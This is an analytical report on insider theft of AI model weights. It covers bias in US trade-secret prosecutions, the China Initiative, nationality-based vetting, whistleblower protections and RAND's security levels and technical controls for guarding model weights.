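The Justice Department issued press releases about 83 percent of the defendants with Chinese names and 51 percent of those with Western names. Timing may explain part of that gap, since the releases that Fang and Li found mostly concern cases from 2014 onwards, when more defendants were Chinese. Either way, an engineer who follows the news may conclude that prosecutors are mainly interested in people with Chinese names, which would make prosecutions less of a deterrent to everyone else.

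### Ethnicity or nationality?

In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, the China specialist Mulvenon rejects Kim's methods and data. He concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in China-related technology theft. If he is right, a list of Chinese names mixes two distinct groups: Chinese citizens, whom a rival government can recruit and pressure, and Americans whose families came from China.

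Fang and Li's figures allow a partial test of whether nationality explains the differences in court outcomes, and it does not fully explain them. Among US citizens, Chinese Americans were 13 percentage points more likely than others to have their case end in dismissal or acquittal. Their outcomes did not differ significantly from those of Chinese nationals. Nationality seems to matter more for punishment. Among people who pleaded guilty, Chinese Americans were 28 percentage points more likely than Chinese nationals to get only probation.

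Mulvenon is mainly explaining who steals, while Fang and Li are asking how strong the charges were, so these results don't refute him. Even if most people who steal for China are Chinese citizens, prosecutors could still have brought too many weak cases against Americans with Chinese names. The sample included only 57 Chinese Americans, some of whose cases were still open, so neither side can claim much precision.

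### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said it would identify the most important Chinese trade-theft cases, give them enough resources and resolve them quickly, according to JD Supra. The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative. In *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, the advocacy group APA Justice counted 71 prosecutions on the department's June 2021 list and linked 23 cases to 24 scientists.

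Many of those scientists were not accused of stealing anything. Guo reports that from 2019 the programme largely targeted academic researchers, often for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for federal grants. That can be a serious crime, but it is not theft of a secret. Universities are also an unlikely place to find such theft, since academics build their careers by publishing. Kim found that only 3 percent of cases under the Economic Espionage Act involved secrets from academic or government research institutions.

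Some officials wanted the cases to frighten people. Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, said of a related inquiry into researchers that "you want a little bit of fear out there". That fear might persuade a professor to fill in a form more carefully, but it gives an engineer at a private company no particular reason not to steal a file.

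The results are disputed partly because people count different groups. Rowe, a law professor, found in the *William & Mary Law Review* that almost all of the prominent professors she studied were convicted of some crime, but prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage. Guo's count of failed prosecutions includes researchers outside that group. In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped five prosecutions in a single day, all against researchers accused of lying about links to the Chinese military.

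On February 23, 2022, the department ended the programme. Matthew Olsen, head of the department's National Security Division, explained why in a speech (Olsen, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). He did not concede that any case was biased, and said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He worried that the loss of trust would itself damage security. The department would still pursue Chinese espionage, as part of a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. In academic cases, his division would check the evidence of intent, whether a false statement had mattered, and whether national or economic security was at stake. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would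 be less likely to face charges.

### Four cases that collapsed

Each of Olsen's tests corresponds to something that had gone wrong in an earlier case. Two of the best-known failures predate the Initiative.

**Xi Xiaoxing** chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. In May 2015, about a dozen armed agents arrested him at home. Prosecutors said he had emailed the design of a secret device called a pocket heater to China, but the blueprint was for a different device, and anyone could look it up in a patent. Prosecutors dropped the charges within months. As Kim points out, Xi could have cleared up the mistake if investigators had shown him the blueprint first, as they often do in white-collar cases.

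In 2014, prosecutors accused **Sherry Chen**, a government flood forecaster, of taking data on American dams for a former colleague in China. According to Econlib, she had used a shared office password for her own work. Prosecutors also charged her with making a false statement because she told investigators that she had last seen a former classmate in "I think, 2011", when it was 2012. They dropped all the charges after five months, but her employer dismissed her anyway.

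Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA, which had funded his research. The jury deadlocked, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to deceive NASA, according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*.

**Franklin Tao**, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first professor charged under the China Initiative. In 2022 a jury found him guilty of wire fraud and of making a false statement about his links to a Chinese university. The judge threw out the fraud verdicts. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Denver overturned the false-statement conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the statement could have influenced any funding decision.

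After the Xi and Chen cases, the department required experienced national-security prosecutors in Washington to oversee all espionage-related cases, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2016. Prosecutors can avoid such a rule by choosing a different charge. Kim suspects that some local prosecutors had already done so, and Xi faced only wire-fraud charges. These four cases are not a fair sample of prosecutions, because people remember them for having failed. But none of the four defendants had stolen a trade secret, and in at least two cases a short conversation with an expert would have shown that.

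### Attempts to bring it back

The House of Representatives has tried repeatedly to revive the programme. In September 2024 it voted 237 to 180 for a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party (McKenzie 2024, *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative*). The sponsor, Lance Gooden, said that the department's review had found no bias in any case, and that foreign governments tend to recruit people of their own origin. The Senate did not pass the bill.

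A year later the House Appropriations Committee tried again, voting 34 to 28 to advance a spending package with instructions to restore the programme's policies, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). Chu and Hirono, who opposed the move, quoted in a letter the order to re-establish an office against Chinese espionage in business and academia. Congress removed the language before the final vote in January 2026, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026).

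The department may not need an instruction from Congress to revive the China Initiative. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended the MIT professor Gang Chen against charges that the department later dropped, said that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He told a meeting of Asian American scholars that scrutiny of researchers with links to China had risen sharply, though most investigations had not led to charges, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports similar claims from immigration lawyers and activists. They see these cases every week, but they also represent the people under investigation, and without charges there are no case outcomes against which to check their claims. The programme had not formally returned as of June 2026.

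### Should AI companies vet staff by nationality?

Nationality is somewhat relevant to whom a company should trust with model weights, because China's government recruits among its citizens abroad, can threaten their relatives at home, and will not extradite them. But these risks come from a person's ties to China, and citizenship is a poor measure of those ties. Jin, Zheng and Gong had all become American citizens before their arrests, so screening out Chinese nationals would not have excluded them. Nor would it have excluded Anthony Levandowski, or Peter Williams, an Australian whose country is a close American ally. In Kim's 2021 data, 42 percent of defendants were accused of stealing for someone in the United States.

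An example with invented numbers shows how much a ban on Chinese nationals would achieve. Suppose that 200 people can reach the weights, 40 of them Chinese nationals, and that each Chinese national has a 0.5 percent chance of stealing the file in a given year, compared with 0.1 percent for everyone else. This difference is deliberately large. The company then has a 30 percent chance of at least one theft that year. Removing all 40 would cut the chance to 15 percent, but on average 39.8 of them would have stolen nothing that year. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten thefts by anyone would cut the chance to about 3.5 percent without removing anyone.

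A ban could also make thefts harder to discover. A company wants to hear from an engineer whose parents have been visited by Chinese security officers. Kim argues that charging people over small misstatements discourages loyal Asian Americans from talking to investigators. An employer that treats its Chinese staff as suspects probably discourages them from coming forward too.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by race or national origin, so a company may not refuse someone access because they were born in China or have Chinese parents. The law makes an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance, but few jobs at commercial AI laboratories do.

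In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid employers from requiring American citizenship, unless the rule has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A rule against Chinese citizens alone would be much harder to defend than one that applied to all non-citizens. A separate immigration law bars citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. It does not cover engineers on temporary work visas, though many courts let non-citizens sue under an older civil rights law.

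The main exception is for distinctions that the government requires. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, for example, required the company to treat its foreign employees differently. But export rules don't justify distinctions beyond those they require. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that, citing export compliance, it had asked permanent residents for documents they did not need to show.

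The law allows thorough vetting if a company applies it to everyone with the same access. The company can ask every engineer with access to the weights about second jobs, start-up plans, foreign government funding and approaches from recruiters, and repeat the questions each year. These questions would have been relevant both to Ding, who hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google, and to Levandowski, who was preparing to found a company in California. Someone who plans to steal may lie, but a false answer gives the company grounds to withdraw access without first proving a theft.

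## Do prosecutions drive away researchers or silence whistleblowers?

Prosecutions can also have what lawyers call a chilling effect on people who do not intend to steal anything. A scientist may drop a project with colleagues in China, or an engineer may keep quiet about a dangerous model, for fear that an honest act will look like a crime.

Most of the evidence on researchers comes from the China Initiative and from investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began in 2018. Both dealt largely with undisclosed foreign ties, so they are better evidence of how scientists react to official suspicion than of how they react to trade-secret law.

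### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States, but 89 percent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

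These percentages are probably too high. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to the arrest of the MIT professor Gang Chen, and they could not draw a random sample. They warn that worried people may have been more likely to answer, and that some respondents may have given the answers they thought they should. The survey also had no comparison group, so we don't know how many scientists of other origins were thinking of leaving in the second winter of the pandemic.

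Respondents feared anti-Asian hate and violence as well as prosecution. When the survey asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. In the previous year, 83 percent had been insulted outside work, and those who had were more likely to consider leaving. Fear of doing research still predicted a wish to leave after adjustment for respondents' personal and professional backgrounds.

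Of the 445 people who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said one reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. About two-thirds worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion.

### How many have left?

The same researchers also counted actual departures by searching a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American address and later from a foreign one. They found 19,955 between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began.

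The increase had started long before 2018. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that by that year the number of scientists returning to China annually was already three to five times its level in 2005 to 2010. If the 75 percent figure compares 2021 with 2018, departures had been growing by about 6.6 percent a year until 2018. At that rate, about 1,800 scientists would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did.

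Those 800 cannot all be due to prosecutions. Visa rules tightened in the same years, the pandemic disrupted travel, and Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories. The share of those leaving who chose mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures to China quadrupled, while departures to other countries nearly doubled. Someone who only wanted to escape American investigators could have gone to Canada or Britain, so China's attractions probably explain a good part of the rise. The figures are also counts rather than rates, so they would rise if more Chinese students came to America and went home after their doctorates.

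### Did research suffer?

Prosecutions reduced research in the defendants' own laboratories. After Gang Chen's arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. But prosecutors charged only about two dozen academics under the China Initiative, so any large loss of research must have come from people they did not charge.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a loss in the life sciences. In August 2018, the NIH's director asked American universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the resulting investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, nearly all because of links to China. Some lost their funding or their jobs, but criminal investigations were rare.

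The study compared 35,140 senior scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Its method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (change in the China group) − (change in the comparison group)

Citations fell in both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 in the China group and 0.87 in the comparison group, which corresponds to a relative loss of about 9 percent for the China group. The study's estimate, which adjusts for earlier productivity and Asian heritage, is about 10 percent.

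The number of papers hardly changed. Papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, fell by about 2 percent relative to the comparison group, and papers of all kinds by about 1 percent, so most of the apparent damage is to the work's influence. The study can't distinguish whether the papers became worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

The pandemic is the main rival explanation, since China closed its borders for almost three years. The gap began to appear in 2019, before the virus spread, and it was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. Both suggest that the investigations played a part. The gap was also larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, but closed borders would have had the same effect. Scientists at universities with publicised investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. That could mean that fear spread well beyond the people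 under investigation, or that something else affected everyone who worked with China.

Interviews with 12 scientists help explain what changed. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had stopped starting projects with Chinese partners and, as a result, lost students, equipment and lines of research they considered their best. Some felt they had to choose between federal grants and their collaborators.

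Suspicion of China now influences decisions even when nobody is under investigation. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed research proposals to American policymakers and scientists. Both groups were less willing to support an otherwise identical proposal if a key partner worked in China rather than Germany. Scientists of Asian origin reacted in much the same way. Ending prosecutions would not by itself remove that reluctance.

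### Where do leading AI researchers train and work?

No study like the one on NIH investigations exists for AI, but there are good figures on where AI researchers come from and where they work. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Fifty-seven percent took their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. Forty-one percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. Three years earlier, 27 percent worked in China and 46 percent in the United States.

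American AI still depends heavily on people who trained in China. They made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Carnegie reports that the share has since risen by four percentage points. These figures count conference authors, who are only a rough guide to who works near a frontier model because the leading companies publish little. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list indicated that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article.

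Most leading Chinese AI researchers who came to America have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The loss was small, even though the period included most of the China Initiative and the pandemic.

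Some of the ten who went to China were very capable. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. He seems to have been motivated more by ambition than by fear. His doctoral supervisor recalled him saying that he would regret it all his life if he never tried to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026).

The larger change is among researchers who never come to the United States. The share of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment study suggests that better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules are the likely causes, and does not list prosecution. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers have never had an affiliation outside China. Prosecutions cannot have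 driven them out of the United States, though America's reputation for suspicion may have helped discourage some of them from applying.

Departures may have increased recently. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China, a trend that a sample ending in 2025 would largely miss. But the Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026). It has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the usual work permit for foreign engineers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). A fee that large probably influences more hiring decisions than the small chance of a wrongful prosecution.

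### How could this weaken security?

Security engineers come from much the same pool as other AI staff. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). If suspicion drives some of them away, companies will have fewer people who can build access controls or notice a colleague's unusual download. A researcher who moves to a Chinese laboratory also brings years of know-how, much of it legally. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restricting educational exchange risks weakening the American talent system more than it harms China.

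Fear can also stop people from reporting approaches by foreign agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter approaches five engineers at a company and each has a 40 percent chance of telling security staff. If they decide independently, the chance that the company hears from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^5 ≈ 92 percent

If fear of becoming a suspect cuts each engineer's chance of reporting an approach to 10 percent, the company's chance of hearing about it falls to 41 percent. None of the studies above measured how often people report approaches, so the size of this effect is unknown. But when Xie and colleagues asked scientists why they felt unsafe, 37 percent feared that the American or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators, which is a good reason to avoid both governments.

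Resentment is a third danger. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that Asian colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated", according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research. The employee research described earlier found that people who felt badly treated were more likely to misuse computers, and that employers' deterrents did little to weaken this motive. Very few resentful employees would steal a model, but a company with irreplaceable weights has reason to avoid making more employees resentful.

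The government probably wanted to stop a few of the lost collaborations, as supporters of the investigations could argue. But the decline that Jia and colleagues measured extended across most institutions and many fields, including some with no obvious connection to national security.

### Which laws protect whistleblowers?

An employee who reports wrongdoing may be prosecuted or sued for revealing a secret, and may also lose their job. American law deals with these threats separately.

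In 2016, Congress added an immunity to the Economic Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal statute.

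California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, protects certain employees from retaliation and bars developers from using contracts to stop those employees from reporting. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a similar protection nationwide. It would cover reports about security lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology, such as an engineer's report that a company's weights were badly guarded. Senators introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the referral. Twenty-two groups have written in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator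 Chuck Grassley's office. Like the bills on model theft, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

| | Federal immunity | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Liability under trade-secret law | Retaliation and restrictive contracts | Retaliation and restrictive contracts |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former AI workers |
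| What they can report | A suspected violation of law | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Security lapses, violations of federal law and serious public dangers |
| To whom | American officials or a lawyer | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| Status | In force since 2016 | In force since January 2026 | In a Senate committee |

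Contracts may silence more people than the threat of prison. Grassley, the bill's sponsor, blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging AI employees from going to the government. A company can threaten to enforce an agreement the day after someone speaks, without first persuading a prosecutor to bring charges.

### From safety reports to weights

Suppose a safety engineer in California reads internal test reports showing that a new model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company has publicly said that the model does not. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer has reason to suspect that the company has broken the law.

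If the engineer confidentially gives the reports to California's attorney general for that reason alone, the federal immunity applies. SB 53 also bars the company from firing the engineer for it, because assessing such risks is part of the engineer's job. A colleague in marketing who sent the same reports would have the immunity but not SB 53's protection, and would need to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

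The immunity covers disclosure but does not expressly cover the copying that comes before it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the suit go ahead because the court did not yet have the facts needed to decide whether the immunity applied. The immunity also does not protect against other charges, such as computer fraud.

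The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. If the company had published its results honestly and released the dangerous model anyway, it might have broken no law. SB 53 could still protect the engineer's job, but the federal immunity might not apply. But the ordinary trade-secret offence requires an intent that someone profit, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that against someone who went to a regulator.

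Reporting to a foreign regulator is riskier. The immunity refers only to federal, state and local officials, so it does not cover a report to the European Commission or a British agency. The heavier offence of economic espionage does not require an economic benefit, and a prosecutor could argue that the report benefited a foreign government. Such a case seems unlikely, but an engineer could not rule it out.

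If the engineer gives the reports to a newspaper, neither the federal immunity nor SB 53 applies. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. Prosecutors would still find it difficult to win a conviction without proof that the engineer intended someone to benefit economically. The newspaper would be in a stronger legal position than the engineer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster that aired an illegally recorded conversation of public importance, because the broadcaster had played no part in the recording.

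Suppose the engineer copies the weights too. The wording of the immunity might cover giving them confidentially to the attorney general, since they are also a trade secret. But the engineer would have to explain why an official needed the whole model when the test reports already showed the danger. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files, about a ninetieth of the size of a one-terabyte model, while looking for evidence of fraud. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against her on the company's contract claim, partly because she had taken so much more than she needed.

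Whistleblower protection clearly ends if the engineer posts the weights online or keeps a copy at home as insurance, because a public post is not confidential and keeping a copy is not reporting anything to anyone. The engineer might still avoid a trade-secret conviction for lack of a profit motive, but that would be due to a gap in the offence rather than any protection for whistleblowers.

### Would a law about weights alone avoid these harms?

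A law that punished only the unauthorised copying of closed models' weights would not affect most legitimate work. Scientists who avoided federal grants mostly feared making a mistake on a form, but someone is unlikely to copy a terabyte of weights to a personal drive by mistake. Researchers could publish, change jobs and work with Chinese colleagues without copying the weights, and whistleblowers could still take test reports to a regulator.

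However, even a carefully worded law would not control whom investigators suspect. AI companies constantly move checkpoints for backups and tests, and an engineer may sometimes send one to the wrong server. If the FBI treated such errors as suspicious mainly when the engineer had a Chinese name, a narrow law could frighten people as much as a broad one. Prosecutors could also charge someone over a small misstatement, as they did with Sherry Chen.

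Congress would also have to decide which weights to cover. Academics routinely share small models and modify open ones, so a law that covered all private weights would affect a lot of ordinary research. A law limited to the most capable closed models would affect only people at a few companies and their partners.

A new law against stealing weights would add most to existing law if it also covered people who publish weights without wanting anyone to profit, but they are also the thieves most likely to see themselves as whistleblowers. The existing immunity for whistleblowers applies only to trade-secret law, so Congress would need to extend it to the new offence. Congress could also let regulators examine a model on the company's own computers, so that an engineer with a genuine complaint would not need to take the weights.

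## Which technical controls stop an insider?

Besides relying on the threat of prison, a company can make its model weights hard to copy. Most ways of doing this work whether the insider wants money, serves a foreign state or acts from conviction. They differ in how much they slow down honest researchers and in which employees could still take the weights.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, the usual yardstick, lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The human intelligence category covers bribery, extortion and job candidates planted by an outside organisation. Insiders can use many of the other vectors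 too, because they already have a login and a badge. The experts disagreed about a great deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, money and time. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, and RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters became feasible. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has the defences from SL1 to SL3.

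| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation | What it adds against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; a log of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | Hardened interfaces, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme |
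| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware caps on outgoing data, bans on personal devices |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks; nobody works alone with the system |

SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary security, and RAND warns that it does not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is the first level designed to stop them, but RAND has in mind a disgruntled employee or someone similar. SL3 is probably not enough against an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, who has that service's money and expertise as well as their own access.

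The levels are expert judgments, not a certified standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

The levels have since come into common use, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to them in their safety policies. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and built a parallel set of levels for know-how.

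### Fewer copies and fewer people

Limiting the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access reduces the opportunities for theft. At SL2, a company keeps the weights off laptops and either prevents stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3, it stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer make extra copies for convenience. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 to work on them directly in an isolated room, and at most 20 to copy them. Access permissions expire unless someone renews them.

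Giving fewer people access can greatly reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier invented example, 200 people had access, each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights in a year, and the company had an 18 percent chance of losing them. If only 20 people had access, the chance would be 2 percent, about the same improvement as deterring nine thefts in ten.

RAND's experts disagreed about few points more than how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. An engineer who has to repair a failed training run at night may need access at once, and a researcher without it has to wait for a colleague. The people who keep their access could also still steal the weights, and they are likely to include senior technical staff who understand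 the other controls well.

Limiting staff access works only for copies that the company controls. An employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that the customer held by agreement, and limits on Mistral's own staff would not have prevented that. At SL3, RAND recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights.

### Two-person approval

Under this rule, also called multiparty authorisation, one employee requests a sensitive action and another must approve it before the system carries it out. At SL3, at least two people approve every change to the code that guards the weights, and security staff review other sensitive actions. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve making a full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights are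 also delayed by at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice and block a malicious one.

The rule is powerful because few employees would be willing to steal. With the same 200 people and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the probability that at least two would be willing in the same year is less than 2 percent, and those two would still have to find each other. The rule works well against a lone employee who is about to join a rival. It also gives some protection to an employee under coercion, who can truthfully tell the blackmailer that they can't steal the weights alone.

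The second person is often honest but busy. A colleague who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, in which case the rule adds delay but little security. An approval rule would restrain a senior insider like Peter Williams, who oversaw the inquiry into his own leak, only if it applied to managers and no manager could switch it off.

### Using weights without reading them

Most staff need a model's answers, not its weights, so a company can put a program between them and the weights. At SL3, every authorised user, including the most trusted researcher, works through a hardened interface of this kind. RAND describes several versions that allow different kinds of work.

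The simplest interface accepts text and returns text, which is enough for anyone who only wants to run the model. Fine-tuning requires a more complex interface, through which the researcher sends in examples and gets back the output of the model's last layer. The researcher then sends back gradients, which are numbers indicating how that output should change to reduce the error. The server uses the gradients to update the weights internally, so the researcher can train the model without seeing the weights.

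Some research fits neither pattern. People who study how a model works internally often want to inspect any part of it with code they have just written. RAND would let them upload that code to a secure server that can return only a small amount of data. Alternatively, they could work freely in a room where the computers have no outside connection and no storage device may enter or leave. The room gives them the most freedom, but it is expensive and hard to provide for hundreds of people.

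A rule that lets employees use model weights only through a restricted interface would mainly burden researchers who do debugging and interpretability work (the study of a model's internal workings). RAND acknowledges that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights, so a company that adopted the rule would have to rewrite those tools. The rule would prevent the easiest kind of theft, in which an engineer copies a file they are allowed to open for work. The engineers who build and maintain the interface could still weaken it, so RAND requires two people to approve changes to the interface's code.

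### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while moving them between machines, but ordinary processors have to decrypt them to calculate with them. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read.

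RAND sets several conditions for the sealed area to protect weights. The area must generate the decryption key and never release it. It must run only code that the company has audited and signed in advance, and that code must be able to output the model's responses but not the weights or the key. An administrator could then restart the machine or switch it off but could not read the weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, however, the technology was still immature for the graphics processors that run AI models, and existing versions did not protect against hardware tampering. At SL5 the company would also keep the weights in tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune the model but have no function for exporting it. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

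Confidential computing restricts system administrators and cloud companies' staff, whom the company has to trust under most other controls. Researchers lose flexibility because the company has to audit their code before it can run inside the sealed area. Whoever audits and signs the code could still betray the company, so that job also needs more than one person.

### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on how fast data can leave turns the size of the file into a defence. The time needed to send it is

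time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days. RAND's suggested limits are far lower:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
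| 5 percent of the file per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for one server at SL3) | 285 years |

A cap mainly delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices. If a company with a 1-megabit cap detects and stops a transfer within a week, less than 8 percent of the file will have left. But Google took a year and a half to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, long enough for the whole terabyte to leave several times over under the same cap. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a compressed or partial copy may still be valuable. On that assumption, the theft would take about nine days instead of 93.

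RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota for sending out data of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to send out a terabyte, but 50 together could do it in 20 months. A company that used individual quotas would therefore need a limit on the total as well.

The experts disagreed heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The second view is easier to understand at SL4, where the cap applies to every connection out of the protected setup, including the one that carries answers to customers. Five percent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 400 tokens of text, per second, and a cluster serving many customers at once can easily produce more. A company could divide its service into many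 small protected setups, each with its own cap, but it would have to design its data centres around that. A strict cap is much easier to work under in a research environment, where people need fewer and smaller outputs.

The advantage could also disappear. RAND warns that if much smaller models became dangerous, caps might no longer be practical.

### Keeping devices away from the weights

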